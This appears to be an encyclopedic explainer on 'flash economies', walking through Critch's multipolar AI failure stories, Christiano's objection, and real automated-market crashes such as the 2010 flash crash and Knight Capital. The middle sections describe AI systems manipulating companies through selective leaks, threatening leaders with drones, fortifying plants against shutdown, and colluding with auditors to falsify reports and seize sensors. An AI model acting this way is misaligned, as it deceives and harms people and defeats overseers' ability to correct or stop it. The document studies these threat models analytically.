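# Flash economies: fast failure in an economy of many AI systems

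## What a flash economy is

A flash economy is an economy of automated organisations that trade, acquire assets and build so fast that people lose control of it within weeks or months. They lose control through the interaction of many AI systems, each doing business on its own account, with no single system running the economy.

The term comes from Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who had earlier worked as an algorithmic stock trader at Jane Street. On 31 March 2021 he published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a set of stories in which AI leads to human extinction without any one person, company or machine causing it. Researchers working on extinction risk had mostly studied a different danger, a single advanced system whose goals differ from those of its builders. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023),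 a later classification of large-scale AI risks, puts the many-system cases under "diffusion of responsibility" and gives the flash crash of 2010 as a real example. A flash crash is a very fast fall in market prices in which automated trading plays a part and which often reverses soon after. In 2010, trading programs from a variety of companies interacted and cut the value of US shares by more than a trillion dollars in minutes, but people were able to undo the damage. A flash economy would also result from many systems interacting, but it would affect factories and land as well as prices, and nobody would be able to undo it.

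### One power or many, fast or slow

Writers on AI risk call a situation unipolar when one AI system or one group dominates, and multipolar when several AI systems or their owners share power. The extreme unipolar case is a singleton, a single agent or body with no rival able to check it. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and is called fast or slow depending on how long it lasts. *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021) counts a scenario as fast if AI ability jumps over a very short period, and as slow if it improves incrementally.

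Critch's post opens with a table that crosses the two distinctions. He wrote stories only for the multipolar column and marked the unipolar cells as outside the post's scope. The unipolar entries below come from Clarke and Martin's survey.

| | Unipolar | Multipolar |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow takeoff** | One project gradually pulls far ahead of its rivals | Production web |
| **Fast takeoff** | One system quickly comes to outdo people at every task | Flash economy; flash war |

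A flash war, in which automated deterrence systems start a war by mistake, is the military counterpart of a flash economy. Critch included fast stories because they contain the highest share of automated decisions, so a computer scientist can specify more of what happens in them. But he asked readers not to concentrate on the pace, and he takes no position in his post on how quickly a flash economy could form. The post's day-by-day timetable is an illustration, and determining whether anything like it is possible requires other evidence.

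### The production web

The flash economy is a faster version of a story that Critch called the production web. In that story, software firms sell "management assistants" that recommend more profitable decisions, and managers discover that they can hand over nearly all of their work. Companies that automate negotiate faster and close more deals, so the others have to follow or fail. Automated companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities begin to trade mostly with each other and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, until they need nothing from outside the group. Meanwhile, people enjoy cheap goods and generous retirement packages, and regulators lose track of how the companies produce so much. By the time everyone agrees that the companies no longer serve human interests, their facilities are too well defended and too necessary to shut down. The machines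 don't need farmland, drinking water or oxygen, and the companies keep using up the supply that people depend on.

Critch and Russell retold this story in 2023 in four steps. AI spreads while it still benefits its users. Competition then pushes institutions to hand control to AI so they can run faster internally and deal faster with others, which leads them to prefer partners that are also automated. People fail to agree on when and how far to slow this down. Once the automated companies form a closed loop of production and consumption, they have no commercial reason left to protect human well-being. The argument depends mostly on the preference for fast partners, because that preference closes the loop. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a more recent retelling, gives it the same role. Automated firms cluster because they can deal with each other at machine speed, so speed drives events even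 in the slow version of the story. Critch and Russell make the closed loop plausible with analogies, including colonies that outgrew their home countries and a fossil fuel industry that governments struggle to restrain. These analogies don't measure how strongly firms favour a faster partner over a cheaper or more familiar one.

### Robust agent-agnostic processes

Critch meant his stories to illustrate the robust agent-agnostic process, which continues no matter which agents carry out its steps. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one walker, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can take the lead and choose the route, and the group still arrives. Someone who wants to keep one person away from the restaurant may therefore find it easier to talk the whole group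 out of going than to talk that person out of it.

Critch suspects that the same holds for some routes to catastrophe. Correcting or shutting down one AI system or company may not stop the process, and may even be harder than changing the rules under which they all compete. He illustrated this with several versions of the production web story. Software replaces managers first in one version and engineers first in another. In one, the companies abandon slow banks for digital currencies; in another, the banks automate themselves and keep the business. Every version ends the same way, because competitive pressure to produce keeps removing slower methods of production, whoever uses them. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, described it in terms of roles. He would explain such an outcome by looking at the structure of the market (monopolies, unions, regulation and who has captured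 it) before looking at what any particular firm did.

The retellings illustrate what a robust economy would look like, but they aren't evidence that real economies are robust, because the same author wrote all the endings. Whether real economies are robust depends on how badly competition hurts a firm or country that keeps people in charge.

Critch does not treat these processes as agents with aims of their own, nor does he think they are all harmful. For example, he welcomes the idea of using market-like competition to supply good regulation. The concept matters mainly because it suggests a second kind of remedy. A focus on agents leads people to try to give every AI system a strong preference against pushing people aside, but they can also try to reduce the competitive pressure or replace it with more cooperative ways of dealing. Critch thinks both remedies are valuable and arguably necessary,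 though he concedes that nobody has yet worked out how much pressure would be tolerable in any given industry.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Critch noted a strong resemblance between his fastest story and "Autofac", a 1955 novelette by the American science fiction writer Philip K. Dick. In it, engineers build a network of automatic factories to supply the population during a war. The survivors cannot persuade the network to stop before it consumes every resource. They set neighbouring factories fighting over scarce materials, but then find that a ruined factory is sending out metal seeds that grow into miniature copies. Dick's factories copy themselves, compete for raw materials and shower people with goods they did not ask for, but they do not trade.

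The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander brought trade into the idea with his essay *Ascended Economy?* (2016), which starts from a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor, workers, chief executive and shareholders all have human reasons for taking part, and a parent uses one of the cars to drive a child to soccer practice. Software or robots then replace each of these people in turn, for sound commercial reasons, until the company makes batteries for trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies. In Alexander's smallest example, one firm turns steel into mining robots and another uses mining robots to produce steel. The two can go on supplying each other whether or not anybody else wants either product.

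Alexander also stated the main objection to this. The first companies exist to sell to people, the next ones to sell to those companies, and so on. No customer will pay for a loop that serves nobody, so such loops should form only by accident. People should also remain the ultimate shareholders, since a human put up the first money. The preference for fast partners that Critch attributes to firms is in effect a reply to the first part of the objection, because a closed loop can form without anyone wanting it if each firm merely wants quicker deals. It does not address the point about shareholders.

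The timescale also shrank. Alexander imagined an ascended economy running for a few hundred years, and he thought a superintelligent system would probably emerge from a laboratory before one had time to grow. In the production web, robots and software become able to do almost any job within a few years. The flash economy reaches the point of no return in its second year. In September 2021 Clarke and Martin listed "Flash economy" among seven prominent takeover scenarios. They described it as a version of the classic story in which one machine suddenly becomes superintelligent, except that the jump in ability takes several months, which is slow enough for several systems to share in it.

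### DAOs, smart contracts and proxy objectives

The automated organisations in the flash version are decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). Programs called smart contracts control a DAO's rules and funds. They run on a blockchain, a record that many computers keep jointly so that no single owner can alter it. A smart contract holds money or rights and transfers them when a stated condition is met, without a bank or lawyer. In Critch's story, a DAO looks for two businesses that could profit from working together, arranges the deal by email, and collects its cut through a smart contract.

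Early DAOs did very little. Alexander described the best known, "the DAO", as a leaderless investment fund that allocated money by members' votes, and thought such bodies uninteresting as long as algorithms could not make difficult business decisions. Algorithms have since become better at such decisions. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), mostly researchers at Google DeepMind, describe AI agents as "flexible" capital that can automate many kinds of mental work across industries. They expect a large agent economy, closely tied to the human one, to emerge by default.

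The legal form matters because it removes the obvious place for a government to intervene. Alexander's example is a ride-hailing app with no company behind it, which takes payment in Bitcoin and offers a share to anyone who lends it computing power. A government could arrest the programmer, but to close the service it would have to arrest the drivers and passengers. The scenario does not depend on blockchains, however. In the production web, ordinary companies that have handed their decisions to software play the same part.

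A proxy objective is a measurable target that stands in for what people want. Profit is a familiar example. Alexander wrote that the public wants a company to make money without behaving unethically or harming bystanders, which is much harder to measure. Critch gave his DAOs the loose objective of maximising production and exchange in their sector. Clarke and Martin class this as a failure of outer alignment, meaning that the target used in training was wrong from the start, so a system that pursues it faithfully still does harm. The DAOs' true objectives may also differ from the one they were given. Critch described them as large, opaque networks of parameters, tuned to yield productive business practices, and nobody can tell by inspecting such a network what it would favour in new circumstances. Both problems may go unnoticed early on, while maximising production still serves the public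 by making houses and food cheaper.

### Three speeds

The stories treat speed as one quantity, but they combine at least three, and each has its own limits.

Decisions and deals are the easiest to speed up. High-frequency traders, programs that buy and sell shares in fractions of a second, already act faster than any person can follow. Tomašev and colleagues think ordinary bargaining may become similarly fast, which they call high-frequency negotiation, because once most people have an AI assistant to haggle for them, each has a reason to want it to haggle faster. People often could not supervise these negotiations as they happen, so the researchers want safeguards in place beforehand.

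Ownership and control change more slowly. A program can buy a share instantly, but controlling a company also takes votes, board seats, access to the bank accounts and staff who follow instructions, and a court can undo a sale. Control can also shift without any change of ownership. A board that lets software make all its deals, because checking each one would lose it business, has given up much of its control. Control changes in both ways in Critch's story. Most large companies come to depend on deals that DAOs broker, and one rich DAO buys controlling stakes in major real estate firms.

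Physical production has limits that faster bargaining does not remove. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), AI developers can use better software in their research almost at once, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. Across industry, *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that robot factories built with current physical technology could copy themselves about once a year if AI did all the mental work. Their number would then double roughly every year, which is very fast by historical standards. In the last stage of Critch's story, each factory starts five more every day, which is more than two doublings a day and nearly a thousand times as fast as that estimate.

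The danger of a flash economy depends on which of these three automation can speed up, and on which remedies would still arrive in time. If only deals speed up, the likely result resembles a flash crash, which can ruin people but leaves the land and factories in place. A circuit breaker, a rule that automatically halts trading when a price moves past a set limit, can act on that timescale. If control also moves quickly, the remedies are merger reviews, ownership registers and court orders, which all need people. They work only if the response delay (the time from the start of a harmful trend to effective official action against it) is shorter than the time the change takes to become irreversible. Fast construction would make the change irreversible sooner, because a government can take back a company on paper more easily than a defended network of plants that feeds its population.

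## The original story, step by step

Critch's flash economy story takes up only a few paragraphs of *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, under the title "The Production Web, v.1d: DAOs". It begins with a sales promotion and ends in the second year with factories spreading over the planet. Some steps in between need little more than good software, but others need mines, robots and a year without effective government action.

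### Days 1 to 90: software that bargains

On day 1, a fictional company called CoinMart launches a digital currency, GasCoin. It then releases open-source software that bargains in ordinary language, hoping to increase transactions in GasCoin and so raise its value. Developers use the software to build deal-brokering DAOs, which take their commission in GasCoin. Five DAOs are running by day 30 and dozens by day 60.

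This step requires fairly little. The software has to write emails good enough for a manager to agree to a deal. Commissions cover its costs, so it needs hardly any capital. It also needs no buildings, and no consent except from the companies that sign. The law has to let companies pay an organisation that may have no registered owner, in a currency that can be exchanged for something useful. Of the three speeds, only the speed of deals matters here, and deals aren't very fast yet because people still read the emails at their own pace. A DAO gains mostly by running many negotiations at once. The open release also matters, because if CoinMart had kept the software to itself, one company would have held the lead and the story would have been unipolar.

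Within a week of starting to bargain, most DAOs find that better bargaining methods would earn them more GasCoin. They make deals with companies for computing power and use it to experiment. By day 90, many of them can predict human institutions, including the stock market, and can piece together private information from clues. Many also run their own AI research programmes with open-source tools.

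This step is Critch's largest assumption about what the software can do. Software that arranges introductions on day 30 can model institutions "extremely reliably" by day 90, after paying for the improvement out of its earnings. Critch doesn't estimate how much computing power this would take, or name a discovery that would make it possible. The step also depends on the speed of research, which isn't one of the three speeds in the previous section.

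### Days 90 to 180: deals with almost every company

One DAO sets up anonymous news sites. Between days 90 and 100, such sites begin to leak true information about companies, chosen to shift each company's position and make it more willing to deal with DAOs. By day 150, DAOs have business arrangements with almost every major company, and customers get many free goods and services. Other DAOs notice and open their own news sites between days 120 and 180.

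Because the leaks are true, a company can't easily answer them with a denial or a libel suit. Nobody asks the public for consent, and many people don't notice how much of the economy now runs through DAOs. Critch expects that only well-connected executives and government agencies with surveillance powers will notice.

The speed at which large companies sign up is harder to accept. Almost all of them have to get these arrangements past their lawyers, purchasing departments and boards in about two months. One reader who admired *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* similarly complained that nearly all its scenarios assume a large part of the economy always can and does make the most efficient change, even though big firms can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can rebel. The reader thought more detailed scenarios could probably account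 for most of these factors.

Before anyone organises opposition, several DAOs hire mining and construction companies to supply and build large, well-defended facilities. Others pay manufacturers and robotics firms to make machines to run mines and plants. DAO research programmes designed most of these machines between days 90 and 120. Construction on all the projects starts within the first six months.

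Physical production has to move fast from this point on. Designs completed in a month must work when someone builds them, and manufacturers must have spare capacity. Mining companies must accept GasCoin, or the DAOs must be able to exchange it for ordinary money. Local authorities must allow fortified sites without demanding to know who is behind them.

### Months 6 to 12: free houses

A DAO that has grown rich on the stock market buys controlling shares in many major real estate companies. It then starts to build free solar-powered homes and robotic farms to feed people. At first, about 100,000 carpenters work beside robots and finish 10,000 houses a day. Robots gradually replace the carpenters, who get generous severance, and the rate reaches 100,000 houses a day by the end of month 12.

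Falling house prices would normally turn homeowners against the project, so many receive free cars, yachts or second houses to discourage them from lobbying for regulation. Other DAOs subsidise the building because it improves their reputation too.

This step depends on all three speeds, because the DAO must complete deals quickly, take control of large companies within months, and build faster than any existing industry. It needs enough money to buy the companies and then give away what they produce. Competition authorities have to approve the purchases, or fail to stop them, and planning authorities have to release the land. The houses secure public goodwill but contribute nothing to the factories that come later. The farms make a large fraction of humanity dependent on DAOs for food.

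### Why governments hesitate

Some officials become worried. Critch contrasts this with a pandemic, where the harm is plain and governments have an obvious reason to act together. The DAOs appear to be doing good, so governments respond more slowly and with less coordination. An official who wants to stop them has to argue against free homes and free food. Meanwhile, the public reads news that DAOs have selected, and people generally feel that humanity has won the lottery. Some religious leaders call the change a miracle.

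In the slow version of the story, Critch notes that it is hard to build an antitrust case against companies that give their products away, because antitrust law relies on the consumer welfare standard, under which the test is roughly whether customers end up worse off. The same difficulty would apply here.

This explains why no parliament bans the houses, but it explains less well why defence ministries would tolerate fortified plants with unknown owners, especially since surveillance agencies in Critch's story notice the trend early. States often act on security grounds whether or not the public is content, and the story can continue only if every major state refrains from doing so for about a year.

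### Year two: factories that build factories

At the start of the second year, a news site announces that a DAO has brokered a deal among all the nuclear powers to give up their nuclear weapons. Lethal drones have visited some of the leaders to encourage them to comply. The public celebrates. The drone visits are the story's first open use of threats. Critch doesn't explain who made the drones or why no state treats the visits as an attack. The deal also removes the most powerful weapons a government could have used against the DAOs' facilities.

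Three DAOs, including the one that builds houses, then begin to cover the Earth with factories that mine, manufacture and build more factories. When one pulls ahead, they avoid a conflict by dividing the Earth and the space above it into three cone-shaped sectors. Each DAO fortifies its sector in case of a later war. Critch is sure that a singleton could build such factories too, but he thinks they are more likely when several organisations compete, because competition favours whichever produces fastest.

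Over the following months, people come to agree that this economy isn't serving them. By then they depend on it and can't get past its defences. Public consent and law no longer matter, since nobody can enforce a refusal. The story ends in human extinction, as the production web story does.

### Where one failure would stop the chain

| Step | Date | What it depends on | What must be fast |
|---|---|---|---|
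| Bargaining software spreads | Days 1–60 | A currency that companies accept | Deals |
| DAOs learn to model institutions | By day 90 | Computing power from other companies | Research |
| Almost every major company signs | By day 150 | The new skills, helped by leaks | Deals and control |
| Work on mines and plants begins | By month 6 | Company deals; machine designs | Physical production |
| One DAO buys property firms and builds homes | Months 6–12 | Stock market profits; robots | All three speeds |
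| Nuclear powers disarm | Start of year two | Drones; leaders who give in | Control |
| Factories copy themselves | Year two | Robots; defended sites; passive states | Physical production |

Losing any one DAO would change little, because there are dozens and they copy each other's methods. The news sites and free houses aren't essential either, because without them the DAOs would meet resistance earlier but could keep trading. To stop the chain, a failure has to affect something all the DAOs share.

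In the early months, the currency is one such thing. If exchanges stopped converting GasCoin into ordinary money, few mining companies would accept it. But Critch's other versions of the story suggest that automated firms would switch to another means of payment, so the authorities would have to repeat the measure each time. The sudden gain in ability by day 90 has no obvious substitute. If it took three years instead of two months, the later steps could still happen, but at about the pace of the production web.

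The story depends just as much on robots. Without machines that can mine and build, the DAOs would be rich brokers that depend on human workers, who could refuse to work for them. If robots worked well but couldn't build new factories in hours, the machine economy would grow slowly enough to give governments several more chances to act.

### How Clarke and Martin retell it

Clarke and Martin's summary begins the story differently. A breakthrough makes it possible to build highly autonomous systems that can plan far ahead, and the months-long jump in ability follows. Several of these systems become superintelligent, and each comes to run a large part of one industry while faithfully pursuing its crude target. The systems' agreement to divide up the Earth locks in the multipolar arrangement.

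In Critch's text, the DAOs become more capable by trading for computing power, not through such a breakthrough, and he doesn't call them superintelligent. He is also less sure of their true objectives, since nobody can read them. Clarke and Martin add that any state that tries to slow the machine economy falls behind. That pressure appears in one of Critch's slow versions, where countries with lax rules boom, but in his fast version governments hesitate because the results look good. Clarke and Martin's summary also leaves out the drones and the nuclear deal.

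These changes affect which remedies look promising. If a leap in ability starts everything, prevention depends mainly on how developers build, train and share AI. In Critch's version, the leap comes partly from trade, so limits on what software may buy could also prevent it. Clarke and Martin's version is easier to assess because it makes explicit the jump in ability that Critch's story needs by day 90.

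### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped pioneer training AI on human feedback, questioned the production web in the comments under Critch's post. In an interview with the AXRP podcast (2021), he called a system intent aligned if it is trying to do what people want. If every firm in the production web ran on AI that was aligned in this sense with its shareholders, each firm would still automate fully, join the same trading network and produce about as efficiently as its rivals. Competition would push it to reinvest most of its earnings, but wouldn't determine who benefits from the proceeds in the end.

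Christiano therefore asked at what point the firm starts to use its resources against its shareholders. An aligned chief executive that saw a catastrophe coming would discuss it with the board. If food or oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as it did to build factories. He concluded that the story is dangerous to the extent that the individual systems are misaligned. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, reached the same conclusion and also applied it to the DAOs.

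One possible answer is that owners who spend money on human welfare lose out to owners who reinvest everything. Christiano thinks this happens far too slowly to matter. He imagined one owner who saves 95% of their income in a world that saves 99%. He estimated that the owner's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth instead grows in proportion to the savings rate, the owner keeps 10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1), or about 69%, of the original share. Either way, the owner ends up thousands of times richer.

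### Critch's reply

Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree, and that treating nearly perfect alignment as perfect is unsafe. Multiplying 0.9999 by itself a million times gives practically zero, whereas doing the same with one still gives one.

He then described how a firm could drift away from its owners. At first the board meets its automated chief executive regularly to correct its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to act without them. The system may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board would like all the others to stop doing this, but they fail to agree on it, and Critch pointed to antitrust law as an obstacle. Companies can easily make deals about simple goals such as higher production but find it much harder to make deals about protecting human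 values, so the deals they do reach favour production.

Christiano didn't accept that such a chief executive is only slightly misaligned. If it behaves well only when someone can check, and understands that its actions will lead to its owners' deaths, he considers it a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent. Critch was willing to call the firms misaligned, but they still disagreed about how much a firm gains by ignoring human interests. Critch granted that supporting people takes very few resources in the long run, but he expects firms that ignore them to gain a significant advantage early on, while their rivals fail to coordinate. He didn't estimate the size of that advantage, so his reply shows how the drift could happen but not that it would be strong enough.

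Another participant challenged Christiano's starting point, arguing that companies mostly try to raise their share price, which isn't the same as benefiting shareholders. For example, a company can become more valuable by poisoning the place where its shareholders live. Ordinary firms may therefore act against their owners' interests even when nothing is wrong with the AI.

The DAOs are a simpler case. Critch mentions no shareholders, and CoinMart wants as many transactions as possible, so a target of more production and exchange suits it. This explains why someone would train the DAOs on a bad objective. But it also supports Christiano's diagnosis, since the DAOs are then misaligned from day 1 and competition only gives them more room to act.

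### Does speed answer the objection?

Faster growth doesn't help careless owners displace careful ones. In Christiano's example, the share a careful owner loses depends on how many times the economy doubles, not on how long each doubling takes. Growth of 10,000-fold is about 13 doublings. Critch's factories would grow that much in roughly five days if each built five more a day, and the careful owner would still hold at least half of their original share.

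Speed does make a company that pauses for oversight fall further behind its rivals. One commenter suspected that Christiano and Critch really disagreed about how hard the board's checks would be. Suppose that a check takes two days. In the first six months of the story, a company that paused that long might lose a contract. In the factory stage, a rival that skipped the check would grow 36-fold in the meantime, and boards would be under great pressure to give up checking, as Critch describes. Speed therefore weakens Christiano's objection for systems that need frequent correction. It has much less effect on a system that reliably tries to do what its owners want, because that system needs few checks. Such a system could even use its speed to negotiate a slowdown with other firms' systems, as another commenter suggested to Critch.

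Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, extended the objection to governments. If AI advisers were honest, they would warn the leaders of the major powers that everyone, including them, was about to die. A handful of states hold most of the world's economic and military power, so they could realistically agree to force a slowdown. Critch was less confident, and put the chance at 10% or more that competing cultures would give up control step by step this century until humanity died out. Shulman allowed for one exception, in which AI lets tiny firms or countries match the superpowers before the superpowers can block them. The flash economy is an example. Honest advice would help only if states acted on it before the DAOs acquired defended plants and drones, so they would have less than a year.

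A week after Critch's post, Christiano published his own story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (Christiano, 2021), which contains the link he had found missing. People in it no longer understand what automated factories do, so they judge the factories by measurable results. One factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. People respond to each such failure with more sensors and bigger penalties, until only machines understand the sensors. By then, training has taught the machines to keep any trouble out of the reports, and eventually they do this by seizing the sensors and stopping anyone who interferes. The story takes place over about three years, which felt a bit fast to Christiano. He thought a much faster takeoff would be much scarier and a slower one much less scary, mostly because people would have time to solve the problems.

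## How automated markets crash in minutes

Computer programs already do most share trading. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) puts them at 92% of the volume on US stock markets in 2019. Financial markets therefore offer the best record of what happens when many automated systems with rival owners deal with each other faster than people can follow. These markets have crashed in minutes and sometimes in milliseconds.

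### The feedback loop

A crash can start with an ordinary sale. The sale lowers the price slightly, which triggers other sales that traders arranged in advance. Many of these are stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. A lender's software may also sell the holdings of a customer who borrowed to buy them. These sales lower the price further. Meanwhile, buyers see the price falling without knowing why, and many withdraw their offers until they find out.

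Let g be the amount of further selling that each unit of selling causes. A first sale of size S then causes further sales of gS, which cause g²S more, and so on. As long as g is below 1, the rounds add up to a simple total:

total selling = S + gS + g²S + … = S / (1 − g)

Suppose each round of selling causes another round g times as large. If g is 0.5, a first sale of 1,000 contracts causes sales of 500, 250, 125 and so on, and the total approaches 2,000. If g is 0.9, the later rounds are 900, 810, 729 and so on, and the total approaches 10,000. When g reaches 1, each round is as large as the last and the total has no limit. The selling then stops only when the sellers have nothing left to sell, somebody decides the price is low enough to buy, or the exchange halts trading.

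Buyers matter so much because g rises when they leave. Suppose that selling 1,000 contracts lowers a share index by one point, and that each one-point fall triggers stop orders to sell another 500. Then g is 0.5. If half the buyers cancel their offers, selling 1,000 contracts lowers the index by about two points and triggers the sale of another 1,000, so g rises to 1 even though no trader has become more eager to sell.

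The formula gives the size of a crash but not its duration. At g = 0.9, 90% of the selling takes 22 rounds. Those rounds take about a month if people read the closing price each evening and phone a broker the next day, but about two seconds if programs complete a round every tenth of a second. Automation can therefore remove any chance to intervene even when it doesn't change the total loss.

*Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) treats self-amplification as the main cause of the largest crashes in general. It argues that herding and borrowing drive prices up in a boom while making the market fragile, so a crash is less random than it looks. Its author's research group reports that it warned of the 2006 peak in US house prices. People can learn from such a warning that g is rising, but not which day the crash will come.

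### 6 May 2010

The best-documented case began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index traded electronically on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. One contract was worth about $50,000. Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published a joint report on the crash, and *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes its timeline at length. The times below are New York time.

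Investors had been nervous all day about European government debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it already owned. The program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale finished.

This rule created a second feedback loop, through trading volume. High-frequency traders were among the first to buy the contracts, and they quickly resold them. These resales raised the volume, which made the program send more sell orders, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). If each contract had changed hands about 11 times within a minute, the program's own sales would have generated enough volume to make it sell the same number again.

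Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares or index funds, which spread the fall from the futures market to the stock market. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts.

At 2:45:28, offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, worth about $55 million and less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. CME Group, the exchange's owner, told the SEC that the E-mini fell 12.75 points in the last half-second on sales of 1,100 contracts. The last six points of that fall took five milliseconds, as stop orders triggered the sale of about 400 contracts. The gap between the best buying and selling prices, normally a quarter of a point, widened to 6.5 points.

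An automatic safeguard then paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price stabilised and soon began to rise, even though heavy selling continued. One firm that only sold that afternoon kept selling until 2:51, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*.

Many shares kept falling after the futures had started to recover. The New York Stock Exchange switched Procter & Gamble, 3M and Accenture to a slower form of trading between 2:45 and 2:51. But as CME Group noted, orders then went to other venues that may have had fewer buyers, and the declines continued. Between 2:40 and 3:00, traders made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 level. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points. By 3:08 the E-mini was almost back where it had started,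 and most securities had recovered too.

### What the high-frequency traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including which accounts bought and sold. More than 15,000 accounts traded. The researchers identified the accounts that bought and sold all day but held very little at any time, and classed the 16 most active of these as high-frequency traders. These 16 made up about 34% of trading volume in the three days before the crash and 29% on the day of the crash.

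The researchers then measured, second by second, how the traders' holdings changed as the price changed. During the crash, this relationship stayed the same for the high-frequency traders but changed for the market makers, a larger group of slower accounts that also bought and sold all day.

The high-frequency traders had too little capacity to absorb the selling. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the market makers never held more than 1,500. In the minutes before the low, long-term sellers wanted to sell about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers wanted to buy. Arbitrageurs bought most of the difference, but no rule obliged any of these traders to keep buying. Shortly before the pause, the high-frequency traders aggressively sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price fell much further. Kirilenko and colleagues don't claim that these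 sales caused the fall, since prices and holdings affect each other.

The fast programs did on Thursday roughly what they had done on Monday, but with a much larger sale to absorb. This is evidence that they did not break down or switch to new behaviour. A regulator that tested each program separately beforehand might well have found nothing wrong. The crash is therefore a good small example of Critch's point that correcting individual agents may not stop a harmful process.

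The cause is still in dispute. CME Group (2010) objected to the official emphasis on the mutual fund's sale, which made up only 1.3% of the day's volume, and credited the five-second pause with starting the recovery. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund's program never sent orders to sell at whatever price buyers were offering. Menkveld and Yueshen, who studied the program's trades, found that half its orders were of this kind. They also suggested that the usual link between the E-mini and the main S&P 500 index fund may have broken down. Other researchers found that trading was already unusually one-sided hours before the crash. In 2015 the US authorities accused Navinder Singh Sarao, a London trader, of contributing to the crash with large sell orders that he meant to cancel. Sceptics doubted that someone trading on his scale could have moved the market.

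Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, had already concluded in *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010) that there was no single culprit. He pointed to the combination of bad news from Europe, scarce buyers and the fund's program. The formula supports this view, because when g is close to 1, any of several modest sales can start a very large fall. Finding the first sale then explains less than finding out why so few buyers were left. It is also hard to know in advance that a market has reached this state. Regulators took nearly five months to publish their full explanation of an event that lasted about half an hour.

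### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, faulty software at a single US broker, Knight Capital, caused a comparable emergency. Knight handled about 10% of all trading in listed US shares. One of its programs split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the failure to an update of this program in late July.

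Technicians installed new code on seven of the program's eight servers and missed the eighth, which still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the switch that had once turned this function on. The old function also no longer stopped when it had filled the customer's order. It used to do so by counting completed trades, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test the function again.

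When the market opened, customers' orders reached the eighth server, which kept sending trades for each of them without stopping. The program turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It eventually lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for every minute of faulty trading. Knight accounted for more than half of all trading in 37 of the stocks, and the prices of those stocks moved by more than 10%.

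People at Knight had signs of trouble but couldn't use them in time. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but they didn't normally read such messages. After the opening, senior staff saw huge holdings build up in an account with a $2 million limit, but no software enforced the limit. Engineers then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated the old function there too and increased the losses.

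Knight's software repeated its orders whatever the price did, so the failure didn't depend on a feedback loop between traders. The case is therefore better evidence about response delay than about interactions among many systems. Knight owned the servers and had the right to disconnect them at any moment, yet its staff took 45 minutes to stop the orders, and one of their attempts made the problem worse. An outside regulator would have started with less information and less access.

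### Crashes shorter than a human reaction

Much smaller crashes are common. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012, final version 2013), Johnson, Zhao and colleagues searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for moves lasting less than 1.5 seconds in which a price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8%. They found 18,520, at least a dozen per trading day. One crash took 25 milliseconds, while a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to notice that their king is in checkmate.

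The pattern of price moves also changed at about human reaction time. Only events that lasted longer than a second followed a power law, in which larger moves become steadily rarer. Johnson and colleagues interpreted this threshold as the boundary between a market of people and machines and a market of machines alone.

One explanation comes from a model in which N traders watch the last m price movements, each recorded as up or down, and follow whichever of their strategies has worked best lately. The model contains 2^(m+1) different strategies. Very fast programs have to be simple, so m is small. If m is 3, there are only 16 strategies, and 160 programs would average ten per strategy. Programs that share a strategy buy or sell at the same moment without any agreement between them. When many traders share each strategy, the market is crowded and price swings grow in proportion to N. In a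 market with more varied strategies, they grow roughly with the square root of N. A hundred times as many traders would make the swings about 100 times as large in the crowded market, but only about ten times as large in the varied one. Traders running on the same few AI models could become crowded in a similar way.

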